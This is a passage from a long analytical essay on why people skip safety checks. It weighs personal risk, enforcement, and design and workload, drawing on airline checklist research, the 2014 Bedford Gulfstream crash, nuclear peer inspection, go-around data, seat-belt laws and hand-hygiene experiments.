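7. **Correction and sanction.** The response can be a conversation, retraining, removal from flying until the pilot passes a test, dismissal, or action by the FAA against the certificate.

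In the decision rule, most of these steps raise d, while certificates and dismissal account for most of S. But formal inspection alone gives a very low d. A captain who flies 400 times a year and has one line check flies without a check pilot 399 times, and can behave well just for the check. If Erev and colleagues' simulation applies here, inspections this rare would not make many people comply on their own.

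The second pilot is there on every flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that this colleague notices 90% of skipped checklists and comments each time, and that the embarrassment is as unpleasant as losing $3. The colleague reports 2% of the skips they notice, and managers act on half of those reports, with a penalty as unpleasant as losing $300. The embarrassment and the formal penalty then have the same expected cost, $2.70 per skipped checklist. But the embarrassment follows 90% of skips and the formal penalty less than 1%, so a pilot who learns from experience will respond mainly to the colleague.

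This is the strongest part of the airline system, but it is not purely institutional. The colleague could die in the same crash, so personal danger may be part of why they speak up. Two pilots can also agree, without saying so, to skip the same item. The airline and the regulator contribute the requirement for a second pilot, a fixed list for that pilot to read, and managers who will support the pilot who objects.

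Flight data monitoring can detect errors that two complacent pilots might let pass. In the US it is voluntary for the airline, and the FAA generally agrees not to use the data to punish crews unless the conduct was criminal or deliberate. Errors are therefore likely to be detected, but the response is mild. However, monitoring misses a skipped check if the controls were already set correctly, as they nearly always are.

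Much of this chain is missing when someone flies a small aircraft for private purposes:

| Step | In a small private aircraft |
|---|---|
| Approved procedures | No airline procedure; pilots generally use the manufacturer's checklist |
| Pilot certificate | Applies, but the pilot's job seldom depends on it |
| Recurrent checks | A review with an instructor, normally every two years |
| Line checks | None |
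| Second pilot | Usually not required |
| Flight data monitoring | Rare |
| Correction and sanction | No employer; the FAA can act, but seldom sees the flight |

Private pilots have as much to lose in a crash as airline pilots, so comparing the two groups' accident rates is a partial test of the rival views, but the rates also reflect differences in training, aircraft and weather. Crews of private jets are in between in how strictly checklist use is enforced. US rules require them to use a checklist, but an owner who employs two pilots may have nobody checking that they do.

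### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

Companies can also enforce checks on one another. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the US nuclear industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the change in safety standards and management that followed extraordinary, and the success of self-regulation surprising.

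The companies had a financial reason to care about each other's habits. After a serious accident at any reactor, the US Price-Anderson Act can require the owners of all reactors to contribute through charges called retrospective premiums. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, says this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other".

When companies share the cost of an accident, each has less reason to be careful itself but more reason to watch the others. If 50 companies split a $5 billion claim equally, the company that caused the accident pays $100 million rather than the full $5 billion, the same as a company that did everything right. The other 49 also pay $100 million each, so they have a reason to watch it, and INPO gave them a way to do so.

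Its inspection teams include experienced people from other plants. Devanney thinks this made them much better than the government's inspectors at finding problems, because they knew where to look. He is very critical of the regulator, so his comparison deserves some caution, but the argument is plausible because a fellow operator can tell more easily than an outsider whether a check was actually done or only recorded.

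INPO rates each nuclear plant and has shown chief executives one another's ratings at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of peers whose opinions matter to them and who could have to help pay for an accident there. This embarrassment is close to what Nagin calls an informal cost of being caught. It also falls on someone who can change staffing and budgets, unlike a reprimand to a control-room operator.

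Insurance adds financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer has considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, and Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. So although membership is nominally voluntary, a company that left could hardly stay in business.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO's oversight. It keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can fine an operator or order a shutdown. The two work closely enough that INPO helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the US government's account of its nuclear safety to other countries. An executive who ignores criticism from other operators risks facing the same criticism from the NRC, which can close the plant.

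It is hard to say how much INPO achieved, because the regulator, operator training and plant equipment also changed after Three Mile Island, and there were no US plants outside INPO to compare with its members. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which makes frank criticism easier but means outsiders cannot easily check whether the ratings were deserved. The arrangement also depended on unusual conditions, since one company's accident could damage the finances and public support of all the others, and a regulator was already in place.

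### What the view predicts and where it is weakest

If enforcement is the main driver, people should skip checks when nobody is watching, even if their own lives depend on them, and do them more often when someone is. People who face no physical danger themselves should check reliably under good supervision. The Johns Hopkins doctors fit this, since line infections fell after the hospital allowed nurses to stop doctors who skipped a step. A higher chance of being caught should improve checking more than a larger penalty does, and the improvement should fade if inspectors stop coming. A trial that sends inspectors to randomly chosen workplaces can test part of this.

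Evidence that a group of people checked carefully for years with no supervision and no prospect of a penalty would count heavily against the enforcement view. So would evidence that a well-supervised group's checks were no better at catching faults than those of people left alone.

The second possibility points to the main weakness of enforcement, which is that people may do what satisfies the inspector and leave out what the check is for, like the invented pilot who recites the list without looking. The chance of being caught, d, is in effect high for skipping the list and low for reciting it inattentively. If d is close to zero for inattention, even a very large penalty S gives people almost no extra reason to pay attention, though it gives them much more reason to recite the list.

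Enforcers can narrow this gap by checking results as well as records. Flight data show where the flaps actually were. In a simulator, an examiner can set a control wrongly before the crew arrives and see whether they find it when they run the checklist. This is as close as an airline can safely get to reproducing the accident. But crews in a simulator know they are being tested, and may look more carefully than they would on a late departure with passengers waiting.

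## The case that design, workload and working habits matter more than either

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, think most missed checks involve no choice, whereas people who stress personal risk or enforcement treat a missed check mainly as a choice. In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) reviewed 19 US airline accidents that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. They asked why any crew in the same situation, knowing only what that crew knew, might have been vulnerable to error.

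*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a Helios Airways flight that left Cyprus in 2005. Someone, apparently in maintenance, had left the Boeing 737's cabin pressurisation on manual. The pilots didn't notice during their preflight preparation, or while running two checklists on which they should have caught it. They apparently misread the warning that followed and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people aboard died. Having more to lose would probably not have helped these pilots, or the Republic Airlines crew whose engines stopped in 1983.

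### Slips, lapses and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, someone means to do the right thing but does something else, such as moving the wrong switch. In a lapse, they forget. A violation is a usually deliberate departure from a practice that people consider necessary for safety. Degani and Wiener place the intentional skipping of a checklist somewhere between error and sabotage, because the pilot means to skip it but not to cause harm.

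Threats act directly only on violations. Let m be the chance that someone who has decided to do a check still misses it. The share of checks that person completes is

1 − m if c < pL + dS, and 0 otherwise

Once the stakes are high enough for a pilot to decide to do a check, raising them further helps only if it also makes the pilot less likely to miss items by accident. If the chance of missing an item is 1%, a crew with 200 items to check in a day will miss two on average, however much they fear a crash or an inspector. Fear might reduce that chance by making people more attentive, but the stress could also increase it.

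Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes argue that pilots forget steps because of how normal memory handles routine, well-learned tasks, not because they lack expertise. They found memory failures in only 75 of 1,299 pilot incident reports, about 6%, but pilots file these reports voluntarily and cannot report a lapse they never noticed. Forgetting was more common in serious accidents. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

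### Faults in the lists themselves

One of those accidents led to the NASA study. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and crashed. Wiener told the investigators that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) credits the recommendations of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, with starting NASA's work on the subject.

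Degani and Wiener rode with crews, interviewed pilots, watched crews in simulators, and searched accident and incident databases. They chose not to analyse the reports statistically, because pilots decide what to report and accident files often omit what went wrong with the checklist. Their work therefore identifies kinds of fault but does not measure how common each one is.

The most obvious fault of a paper card is that it doesn't show which items the crew has done. Some pilots kept their place by sliding a thumb down the card, but this fails after a long interruption or when the lines are close together. In nuclear-plant research cited by Degani and Wiener, Swain and Guttman estimated that people omit ten items in a thousand when they cannot tick them off and three in a thousand when they can.

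Length adds to the problem. For the period from engine start to just before take-off, one airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items and another's had 13. If the nuclear estimates held in a cockpit, and each omission was independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one item would be:

| Checklist | No way to tick items off | Items ticked off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 39% | 14% |
| 13 items | 12% | 4% |

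The pilots' motivation does not differ between these cells. The shorter list has its own risk, however, because it leaves out items that the aircraft's computer monitors, and such monitoring can fail. At Detroit, the system that should have warned the crew about the flaps failed too.

Checklists grow partly because managers and regulators use them to show that they have dealt with a problem. At one airline, lowering the landing gear automatically switched on the "no smoking" sign, which was the signal for flight attendants to prepare for landing. After two flights landed with attendants standing in the aisle, the airline's FAA inspector made the pilots switch on the sign by hand and added that step to the landing checklist. This gave the pilots another task at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

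Degani and Wiener also criticise answers such as "set" and "checked", which a pilot can give without reading anything. One tired crew left the previous landing speed in the autopilot, answered "checked and set", and noticed only during the take-off roll. If the list had required them to read out the speed, they would have had to look at it.

Bad timing can also cause a careful crew to miss a step. A crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel truck had come, continued the checklist, and took off without refuelling. According to their report, this item came up too early on about three-quarters of the airline's departures there. In 1988 a Delta crew at Dallas-Fort Worth started an engine late, and the flaps item came near the end of the taxi checklist that followed. They thought they were fourth in line, but the tower cleared them onto the runway within 15 seconds of the engine start.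 The first officer gave the correct answer about the flaps less than a second after hearing the challenge, but the flaps were not extended, and the aircraft crashed.

Some of what Degani and Wiener saw is harder to blame on design. Of six crews they watched flying the 757, two ran none of the in-flight checklists on one short leg at the end of the day. Both times, the captain was responsible for reading the list, and the first officer said nothing. The airline's list was already very short, and Degani and Wiener suspect that this tempted the captains to rely on memory.

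### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Berman, an airline pilot, later watched 60 flights at three airlines from a spare seat in the cockpit. He recorded every deviation from the airline's manual that he could see, however minor. Dismukes and Berman report 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring of the aircraft and the other pilot, and 314 concerned the basic work of operating the aircraft. The error rate was probably well under 1%, because pilots had so many opportunities to make a mistake.

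| Departure from the checklist procedure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Skipping the flow and working straight from the list | 48 |
| Answering without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitting an item, answering it incompletely or in the wrong words, or not calling the list complete | 42 |
| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Running the list from memory | 17 |
| Not calling for the list | 13 |

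Crews corrected only 18% of all departures. They corrected 35% of those in operating the aircraft, 14% of those involving checklists and 6% of those in monitoring. When a pilot failed to call for a checklist, the other pilot prompted him in 10 of 13 cases. But crews corrected only 18 of the other 181 checklist departures, about 10%, in which someone did the list badly.

This weakens part of the case for enforcement. In the invented airline example, a colleague noticed and commented on 90% of skipped checklists. That rate may be about right for checklists skipped entirely, but it is much too high for checklists done badly. Rank also matters. Captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12% of those made by captains.

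It is less clear whether the pilots chose to depart from procedure. Dismukes and Berman did not record intent because they usually could not judge it, but they think most departures were unwitting. The crews had agreed to be observed, which probably discouraged deliberate shortcuts. Still, some shortcuts, such as running a list from memory, were plainly conscious.

Other airline audits found much more deliberate non-compliance. Dismukes and Berman cite one, by Klinect and colleagues, in which it made up 54% of errors. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) cites a later analysis of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which had at least one intentional departure from procedure. These figures cover all procedures, not just checklists, and an observer may misjudge intent. Still, given these figures, the claim that most missed checks are unintentional remains unproven.

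The evidence that working habits matter is somewhat better. Crews on their first day together deviated from procedure 18.6 times per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, although they had just as much to lose from a crash or a penalty. Dismukes and Berman think pilots coordinate better, and challenge each other more comfortably, once they have flown together for a while. Late flights had no more deviations than punctual ones, which is evidence against time pressure as a cause. But only 15 of the flights were late, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

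### How a departure becomes normal

A violation can become routine without anyone deciding to abandon the rule. In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89% of deviations from procedure had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman think pilots can gradually lose the habit of looking carefully without noticing, because the control they are checking is nearly always set correctly already.

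Werfelman reports an NTSB account of "procedural drift", in which crews who never see a check make a difference come to think it unimportant and put their effort elsewhere. Their practice then becomes what the group expects. A newcomer who copies it may never weigh the risk, so the decision rule describes the people who started the habit better than those who adopt it later.

Managers can speed this up. Airlines tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not steady at the right speed and descent rate by a set height, but they also press crews to be on time and save fuel. Nine of the approaches Berman watched were still unstable at that height, and eight of those crews continued. All eight approaches became stable before touchdown, so the pilots probably learned that the rule was stricter than it needed to be.

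The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster-rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

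On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rings that the design did not allow for. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and came back safely. They came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning, and only worse damage alarmed them. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather, but managers went ahead.

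The shuttle engineers studied the fault, unlike a pilot who recites a list without looking, but over time the group changed which results it would accept. An inspector who checked only that they had held each review and signed each form would have found little wrong, and one who shared their standards might have agreed with them. However, Vaughan reconstructed a single case after a disaster, and hindsight can make a gradual decline look more orderly than it seemed to the people involved.

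### What this view would change

People who favour design want checks that are easier to do properly and harder to miss. Degani and Wiener recommend dividing long lists into short groups, putting the most critical items first, and finishing the taxi list near the gate, well away from active runways. The surgical checklist similarly uses three pauses in the operation.

Precise wording helps too. At one airline, pilots were supposed to check gauges on one panel and switches on another before answering "hydraulics" with "checked and on", but some looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman suggest changing the answer to "gauges checked and switches on". They also favour electronic lists that detect the position of some controls and show what remains to be done. To keep pilots attentive, they suggest that simulator instructors ask one pilot to make a deliberate error and see whether the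 other catches it.

An interlock goes further by physically preventing an action until a condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. An interlock works even if the operator is tired, careless or unafraid. But designers can get it wrong. The interlock on the jet that crashed at Bedford failed to stop the pilots from attempting take-off with the controls locked.

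Local ownership affects both working habits and what the group expects. After the success at Johns Hopkins, more than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan joined a programme to prevent the same kind of line infection, and infections fell sharply. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, in *Explaining Michigan* (2011), argue that the checklist alone did not achieve this. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve rather than an unavoidable result of treating very sick people. Teams in each unit led the work, and a network of peers expected them to succeed.

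However, Dixon-Woods and colleagues also credit pressure on hospitals to join and conform, the disciplining effect of infection figures, and the skilful use of firm sanctions. The Michigan results therefore support a mixture of ownership and enforcement. The researchers, two of whom had helped lead the programme, developed their explanation afterwards, and we cannot tell from it how much each factor contributed.

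### Who has a reason to pay for it

Supporters of personal accountability can accept nearly all of this and ask why the bad design survived. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 188 people by Degani and Wiener's count. The company's ships had already sailed with their doors open several times, and a manager had written a memo urging staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was not moving fast enough. Supporters can argue that personal risk failed to prevent the accident because it fell on the crew, who could drown, rather than on the people ashore who set the timetable.

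Dismukes and Berman acknowledge that an airline can hardly adopt practices that raise its costs above its rivals', and say the industry has to weigh safety against efficiency together. Supporters of enforcement can point out that a regulator can impose the same cost on every airline. But US regulators were slow to do so for checklists. The NTSB called for a review of airline checklists in 1969, after another crew took off without flaps, but did not recommend research into checklist design until after the Detroit crash 18 years later. The FAA then told inspectors who oversee smaller airlines that checklists should be "clear, concise, and legible" without explaining what that meant.

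Good habits also need upkeep. Dismukes and Berman want check pilots to pay more attention to checklists, because crews notice what their airline evaluates. This is institutional enforcement, though it depends more on feedback than on punishment.

Personal motives still matter too. Some of the pilots Degani and Wiener watched answered every item without looking, then checked the controls to make sure their answers were true. Others said they ran through their own list from memory just before take-off. No rule required this extra work. The pilots may have done it out of pride in their job or fear of a crash, but they evidently wanted the aircraft to be ready as well as the checklist to be finished.

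## Whether people skip checks that protect their own lives

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with its controls locked. It ran off the end of the runway, went through the airport fence and burned in a ravine. The two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died.

A Gulfstream G-IV has a gust lock, a set of hooks that stop the wind from moving the control surfaces on its wings and tail while it is parked. The crew releases the lock with a red handle while starting the engines. Once the engines are running, a pilot is supposed to move each control fully in both directions. With the lock on, the controls would not have moved freely, so the crew would have known it was still on before they left the parking area.

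In the Bedford accident, the cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes between boarding and reaching the runway, although five were due, according to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). When the pilot in command tried to raise the nose, he found that he couldn't, and said seven times that the control lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had followed the procedure for abandoning a take-off within about 11 seconds of his first remark. They braked after 10 seconds but did not reduce power for another four.

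Data from another recorder on the aircraft showed that the crew had not completed the control check before 98% of the previous 175 take-offs. The NTSB called this intentional and habitual. The 98% covers any check the crew did not finish, whether they cut it short or never started it.

These pilots' own lives were at stake, and both were experienced, one with about 11,000 flight hours and the other with more than 18,000. A pilot who had flown with the more junior of the two several years earlier remembered him doing a complete control check before every flight, though from memory and not from the card, so he had apparently lost the habit since then.

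The company's owners had also warned pilots, in a letter in the operations manual, that wilful disregard of procedures could end in dismissal. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for making crews comply, was one of the two men in the cockpit. Nobody analysed the recorder data, and outsiders did not regularly watch the crew fly. An auditor had passed the company in 2012 without observing a flight. In the decision rule c < pL + dS, the written sanction, S, was large, but the chance of being caught, d, was close to zero.

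Nobody knows why the two pilots stopped doing the check. Both died, and neither had recently flown with anyone else who could explain it. The NTSB thinks procedural drift probably contributed, and that flying almost entirely with each other made it easier. Airlines keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, which makes a private shortcut harder to maintain. The benefit of new pairings seems to conflict with Berman's cockpit observations, in which crews on their first day together deviated more than other crews. Both could be true if pilots get better at catching each other's slips after a few days together, but can come to agree on what to leave out over several years.

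### The same check on 143,756 flights

Investigators examined the Bedford crew's record only because the crew crashed, so it does not show what other crews do. The NTSB found no data on other crews and asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the trade body for companies that use private aircraft, to collect some. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types, from 2013 to 2015.

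| Control check before take-off | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: every required surface moved fully both ways | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial: at least one surface moved fully, but not all | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None: no surface moved fully both ways | 2,923 | 2.03% |

The 2% figure is the better measure of crews who skipped the check, although even some of these may have moved the controls a little. The often-quoted combined figure of nearly 18% also includes partial checks, which are very different from no check. On a G-IV the gust lock holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons together, so a pilot who properly checks even one of them should discover that the lock is on. A partial check can still miss a fault in a single surface, such as a jammed rudder. Some crews in the partial-check row may have stopped only a little short of full travel.

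The personal-risk view predicts that people rarely skip a check their own lives depend on, and the 2% figure is fairly encouraging for that view. Crews did at least part of the check on about 98% of flights, even though they had little reason to expect trouble for skipping it. Their operators had flight data monitoring, but few can have been using it to look for this check, since NTSB had found no figures on how often crews did it. Crews may have done the check for their own safety or out of habit. Only about 1% of business operators had monitoring, so crews elsewhere could well be less careful than those in the data.

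Because the data are anonymous, they don't show whether a few crews skipped most of the checks or many crews each skipped a few. Each aircraft averaged about 379 flights, so the crews of eight aircraft could account for all 2,923 missing checks if they never did one. Alternatively, every crew could have skipped the check about once in 50 flights. The first pattern would suggest a few groups with bad habits, like the one at Bedford, and the second would suggest occasional forgetting or haste. According to the subtitle of Werfelman's article, nearly a fifth of business pilots habitually neglected the check, but the study counted flights rather than pilots and did not measure habits.

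The crash provides a rough test of whether a reminder of the danger changes behaviour. Crews skipped the check entirely on an average of 2.80% of flights before the crash and 1.47% after it. The rate was lowest, at 0.91%, about five months after the crash, but was back to about 2% by the end of 2015. Partial checks did not fall significantly, and the combined rate of skipped and partial checks was 17.58% in the last three months of the study, almost exactly its earlier average. Some crews that had been skipping the check may have started doing part of it.

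Even the temporary improvement may be partly due to chance. The highest monthly rate of missing checks, 6.29%, came in January 2013, more than a year before the crash. Without that month, the average before the crash would be about 2.6%, assuming equal numbers of flights each month. The fall from that lower average is still substantial, but NBAA had no comparison group of crews who had not heard about Bedford.

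### Landings that crews should have abandoned

If an approach is still unstable at a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, airlines generally require the crew to climb away and try again, which is called going around. Going around is a decision rather than a checklist item, but it protects the pilots' own lives, and they usually know the rule.

Flight crews rarely follow the rule to go around, or abandon the landing, when an approach is unstable. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). In a thousand approaches, that is 40 unstable ones and about one go-around. The full report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), cites studies in which 95% to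 97% of crews continued to land from unstable approaches.

To find out why, psychologists at a firm called the Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. About half had both continued an unstable approach and gone around from one within the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. The two groups should therefore contain similar pilots, so differences between their answers should reflect the events they described.

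| Answers from the randomly assigned pilots | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
| The situation felt risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We should not have made that decision (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| My company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| My company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

The two groups differed clearly in the danger they perceived but hardly in the reprimand they expected. The 5-point gap in the third row is not statistically significant. Pilots went around when they felt they were in danger, but this is limited evidence that personal risk matters more than enforcement. Half of them expected no reprimand for breaking the rule, so the survey mostly compares danger with weak enforcement.

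Pilots who went around were also more likely to report wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), poor visibility or a wet or otherwise contaminated runway, so they may have felt more danger because their approaches were more dangerous. The events pilots described were about three years old on average. Someone who landed safely may remember the approach as calmer than it felt, and someone who went around has a reason to remember it as frightening.

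The difference in what colleagues did was larger. Across all the pilots surveyed, 56% of those describing a go-around recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. A colleague's remark may work by making the danger noticeable, by making it awkward to continue, or both.

Managers put little pressure on crews. Among 128 airline managers who answered a separate survey, only 34 would estimate how often crews across the industry followed the go-around rule. Their average guess was 20%, about seven times the true rate. More than a third said they did not talk to every crew who broke the policy, though in some companies that may be someone else's job. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the survey finished it, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that the rest cared even less.

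A couple of airlines told the project that nearly all their crews complied. Their pilots are in no more danger than other airlines' pilots, so if this is true, management can apparently produce a very large change. However, nobody verified the claim, and the report does not describe what these airlines did. Compliance figures also depend on how unstable approaches are counted. Some flight data programmes record one only when the aircraft is outside more than one limit, whereas most policies require a go-around when it is outside any single limit.

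It is also debatable how reckless the other crews were. Pilots thought some of the limits unrealistic, and said they could still correct their speed or descent rate at about 500 feet, when many policies require a stable approach by 1,000. Going around has its own dangers, and crews reported that about one in ten involved something potentially hazardous, such as exceeding a limit of the aircraft. The decision rule needs a small change to allow for this. Let p₁ be the chance the pilot gives to a fatal accident if he lands, and p₂ the chance if he goes around. He goes around if

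c < (p₁ − p₂)L + dS

Suppose the pilot puts his chance of dying at three in a million if he lands and two in a million if he goes around. With his life valued at $10 million, as before, going around is worth $10 to him. If the delay, the fuel and an awkward announcement to passengers cost him the equivalent of $40, he lands. The stake L hasn't changed, but it barely affects his decision because he sees so little difference between the two risks.

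Blajev and Curtis think going around could have prevented about half of all accidents. That would make p₁ much larger than p₂ in at least some of these cases. The pilots' regret suggests they partly agree. Still, continuing an unstable approach is weaker evidence of neglect than skipping a check that takes a few seconds and carries no risk.

### Private, charter and airline flying

Private, charter and airline pilots all risk their own lives when they fly, but charter pilots work under a lighter version of the enforcement that airline pilots face. In the 2010s, US general aviation, which includes private flying, had about ten fatal accidents per million flight hours. On-demand charter had two or three, and the airlines had well under 0.1.

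This pattern is what the enforcement view predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger to oneself is enough. But enforcement is only one of many things that change between the categories:

- Airline pilots have more training and fly more often, and airlines turn away applicants who don't meet their standards.
- Airliners have two pilots, at least two engines and better warning systems, while many private aircraft have one of each and few warnings.
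- Airlines use airports with long runways, good lighting and fire crews, and they have dispatchers who help decide whether the weather is fit for a flight.
- Private flights are short, so an hour of private flying contains more take-offs and landings, when most accidents happen.
- Officials estimate private flying hours partly from surveys, so the rate itself is uncertain.

Accident rates are also weak evidence of whether pilots skip checks. Many private pilots crash because they lose control or fly into bad weather, and a completed checklist might not have prevented those crashes.

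Business jets help separate some of these causes. A company that flies its own staff usually operates under much the same light rules as a private pilot, but with two salaried professionals in a modern jet. These flights have a fatal accident rate much closer to that of airlines than to that of private pilots. This suggests that crew, training and equipment account for much of the gap between private and airline flying, and that the gap, which is a hundredfold or more, greatly overstates the effect of enforcement. Enforcement may still do a lot, since regulators also impose training standards and equipment rules.

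### Seat belts

Seat belts offer a cleaner comparison because the same drivers faced the same danger before and after governments began to enforce belt use. In 1984, just before the first state law took effect, observers in 19 US cities found that about 14% of drivers wore seat belts. Today more than 90% of front-seat occupants wear them.

Much else changed over those four decades, including the belts and public attitudes to them, so comparisons over shorter periods are more useful. *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (Dinh-Zarr and colleagues, 2001) covers these, and in the typical study belt use rose by about 33 percentage points after a state passed a belt law. Some states let the police stop a driver just for being unbelted, while others let them issue a ticket only if they had stopped the car for something else. The stricter laws raised use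 by about 14 points more than the weaker ones. Campaigns of extra, well-publicised policing typically added about 16 points.

The fines were often small, sometimes only $25, yet they got drivers to wear seat belts when the risk of death had not. A rough calculation suggests why. In the mid-1980s, about one driver died for every 100 million miles driven in the US, and a belt roughly halves the chance of dying in a crash. Wearing one on a ten-mile trip therefore prevented about one death per 20 million such trips. If a life is valued at $10 million, that benefit is worth about 50 cents per trip, which easily justifies two seconds' effort but is too small for a driver to notice on any particular trip.

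Drivers in the most danger also seem least inclined to wear seat belts, even though they have the most reason to. About half of the car occupants who die are unbelted, although only about 9% of occupants now go without a belt. If that 9% drove like everyone else, going unbelted would raise their share of deaths to only about 15%. Part of the gap arises because observers rarely count at night or in back seats and so miss some unbelted people, but many unbelted people evidently drive more dangerously too.

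Publicity about enforcement may have worked partly by reminding people of the danger, so these studies don't completely isolate the fear of a ticket. They also favour enforcement more than a study of checklists would, because a police officer can see a belt from the roadside, and the belt protects a driver who fastens it only to avoid a fine as well as one who fears a crash. A pilot who recites a checklist only to satisfy an examiner may be less well protected than one who fears a crash.

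### Shunters and aircraft engineers

Railway shunters sometimes go between wagons on foot to couple and uncouple them, and they can be crushed if a wagon moves at the wrong moment, yet they still break rules. British Rail commissioned research on the problem in the early 1990s, and *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (Free, 1994) described the problem as serious.

Lawton (1998), in *Not Working to Rule*, asked British shunters why people in their job broke the rules. The reasons they endorsed most included a quicker way of working, time pressure, inexperience and a heavy workload. Most of these increase the burden of compliance, c, rather than reduce what a shunter stands to lose. Inexperience is different because a new shunter may not know the rule or see the danger. The study was small and relied on shunters' accounts of their own trade, and people may prefer to blame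 the pressure they are under.

The rules could be part of the problem. James Reason, the psychologist who classified unsafe acts, describes a rule that forbade shunters to stand between wagons while a locomotive pushed them together. If a coupling was too short, a shunter could connect it only while the wagons' buffers were compressed, so he had to break the rule to do the job. More supervision would have forced him either to leave the job undone or to hide how he did it. A longer coupling would have solved the problem.

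*Bending The Rules*, a 2016 paper on violations at work by Hudson, Verschuur, Lawton and colleagues, gives reasons that fit both groups of workers. People expect to have to bend the rules to get the work done, they feel skilled enough to work without the rules, they see a chance for a shortcut, or nobody has planned the job properly. Confidence in one's own skill is a particular problem for the personal-risk view, because an expert may know exactly how dangerous a job is for other people and think the danger does not apply to him.

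Aircraft engineers do safety-critical work but aren't aboard when the aircraft flies. If danger to themselves decided whether people follow procedures, engineers should cut more corners than pilots do. Surveys show that some engineers do cut corners. In a survey of Australian engineers by Hobbs and Williamson (2000), nearly a third admitted signing off a task before finishing it. McDonald and colleagues (2000) asked engineers in Europe about a task they had just done, and about a third said they had not followed the official method. Many thought there was a quicker or better way.

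These figures can't be used to rank engineers against pilots, although they don't look obviously worse than the pilots' figures. In one large analysis, pilots intentionally departed from procedure on nearly half of the airline flights. An observer recorded the pilots' behaviour during a whole flight, with hundreds of chances to depart from procedure, while the engineers reported on themselves, either for one task or over a long period. Engineers also sign for their work by name and can lose their licence, so they face imposed accountability even though they face no physical danger. The surveys show that people who aren't physically at risk often depart from procedure, but they don't show that putting them at risk would help.

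### Hand-washing for oneself or for the patient

Hospital staff who don't clean their hands can infect their patients and themselves. *It's Not All About Me* (Grant and Hofmann, 2011) describes an experiment in a US hospital that compared these two risks as motives for hand hygiene. Some soap and gel dispensers had signs with the message that hand hygiene prevents "you" from catching diseases. On other signs, "patients" replaced "you". A third group of dispensers had a slogan that mentioned neither.

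The researchers measured how much soap and gel people used in the weeks before and after the signs went up. Use rose significantly at dispensers with the sign about patients, but not at those with the sign about staff. In a second experiment, observers secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands when they should have, and again only the sign about patients made a difference.

Grant and Hofmann suggest that health workers feel invulnerable because they are around illness all day and rarely catch anything. In the decision rule, this makes p small, and a sign is unlikely to change a belief supported by years of experience. But these workers know their patients are vulnerable. Danger to others made no overall difference in Roth and colleagues' online game, but those players were risking strangers' points, whereas nurses and doctors have chosen a job looking after the people they might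 harm.

Mahar's claim that doctors check less because "only the patient dies" therefore needs a qualification. Harm to someone else can be a stronger reason to take care than harm to oneself, at least when that person is nearby. However, the signs changed what staff were thinking about without changing what they stood to lose. Staff had little at stake personally in most hand-washing decisions, so the result cannot be extended to a pilot who might be killed. The study also covered only a few weeks at one hospital, and people tend to stop noticing signs.

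### The owner aboard Titan

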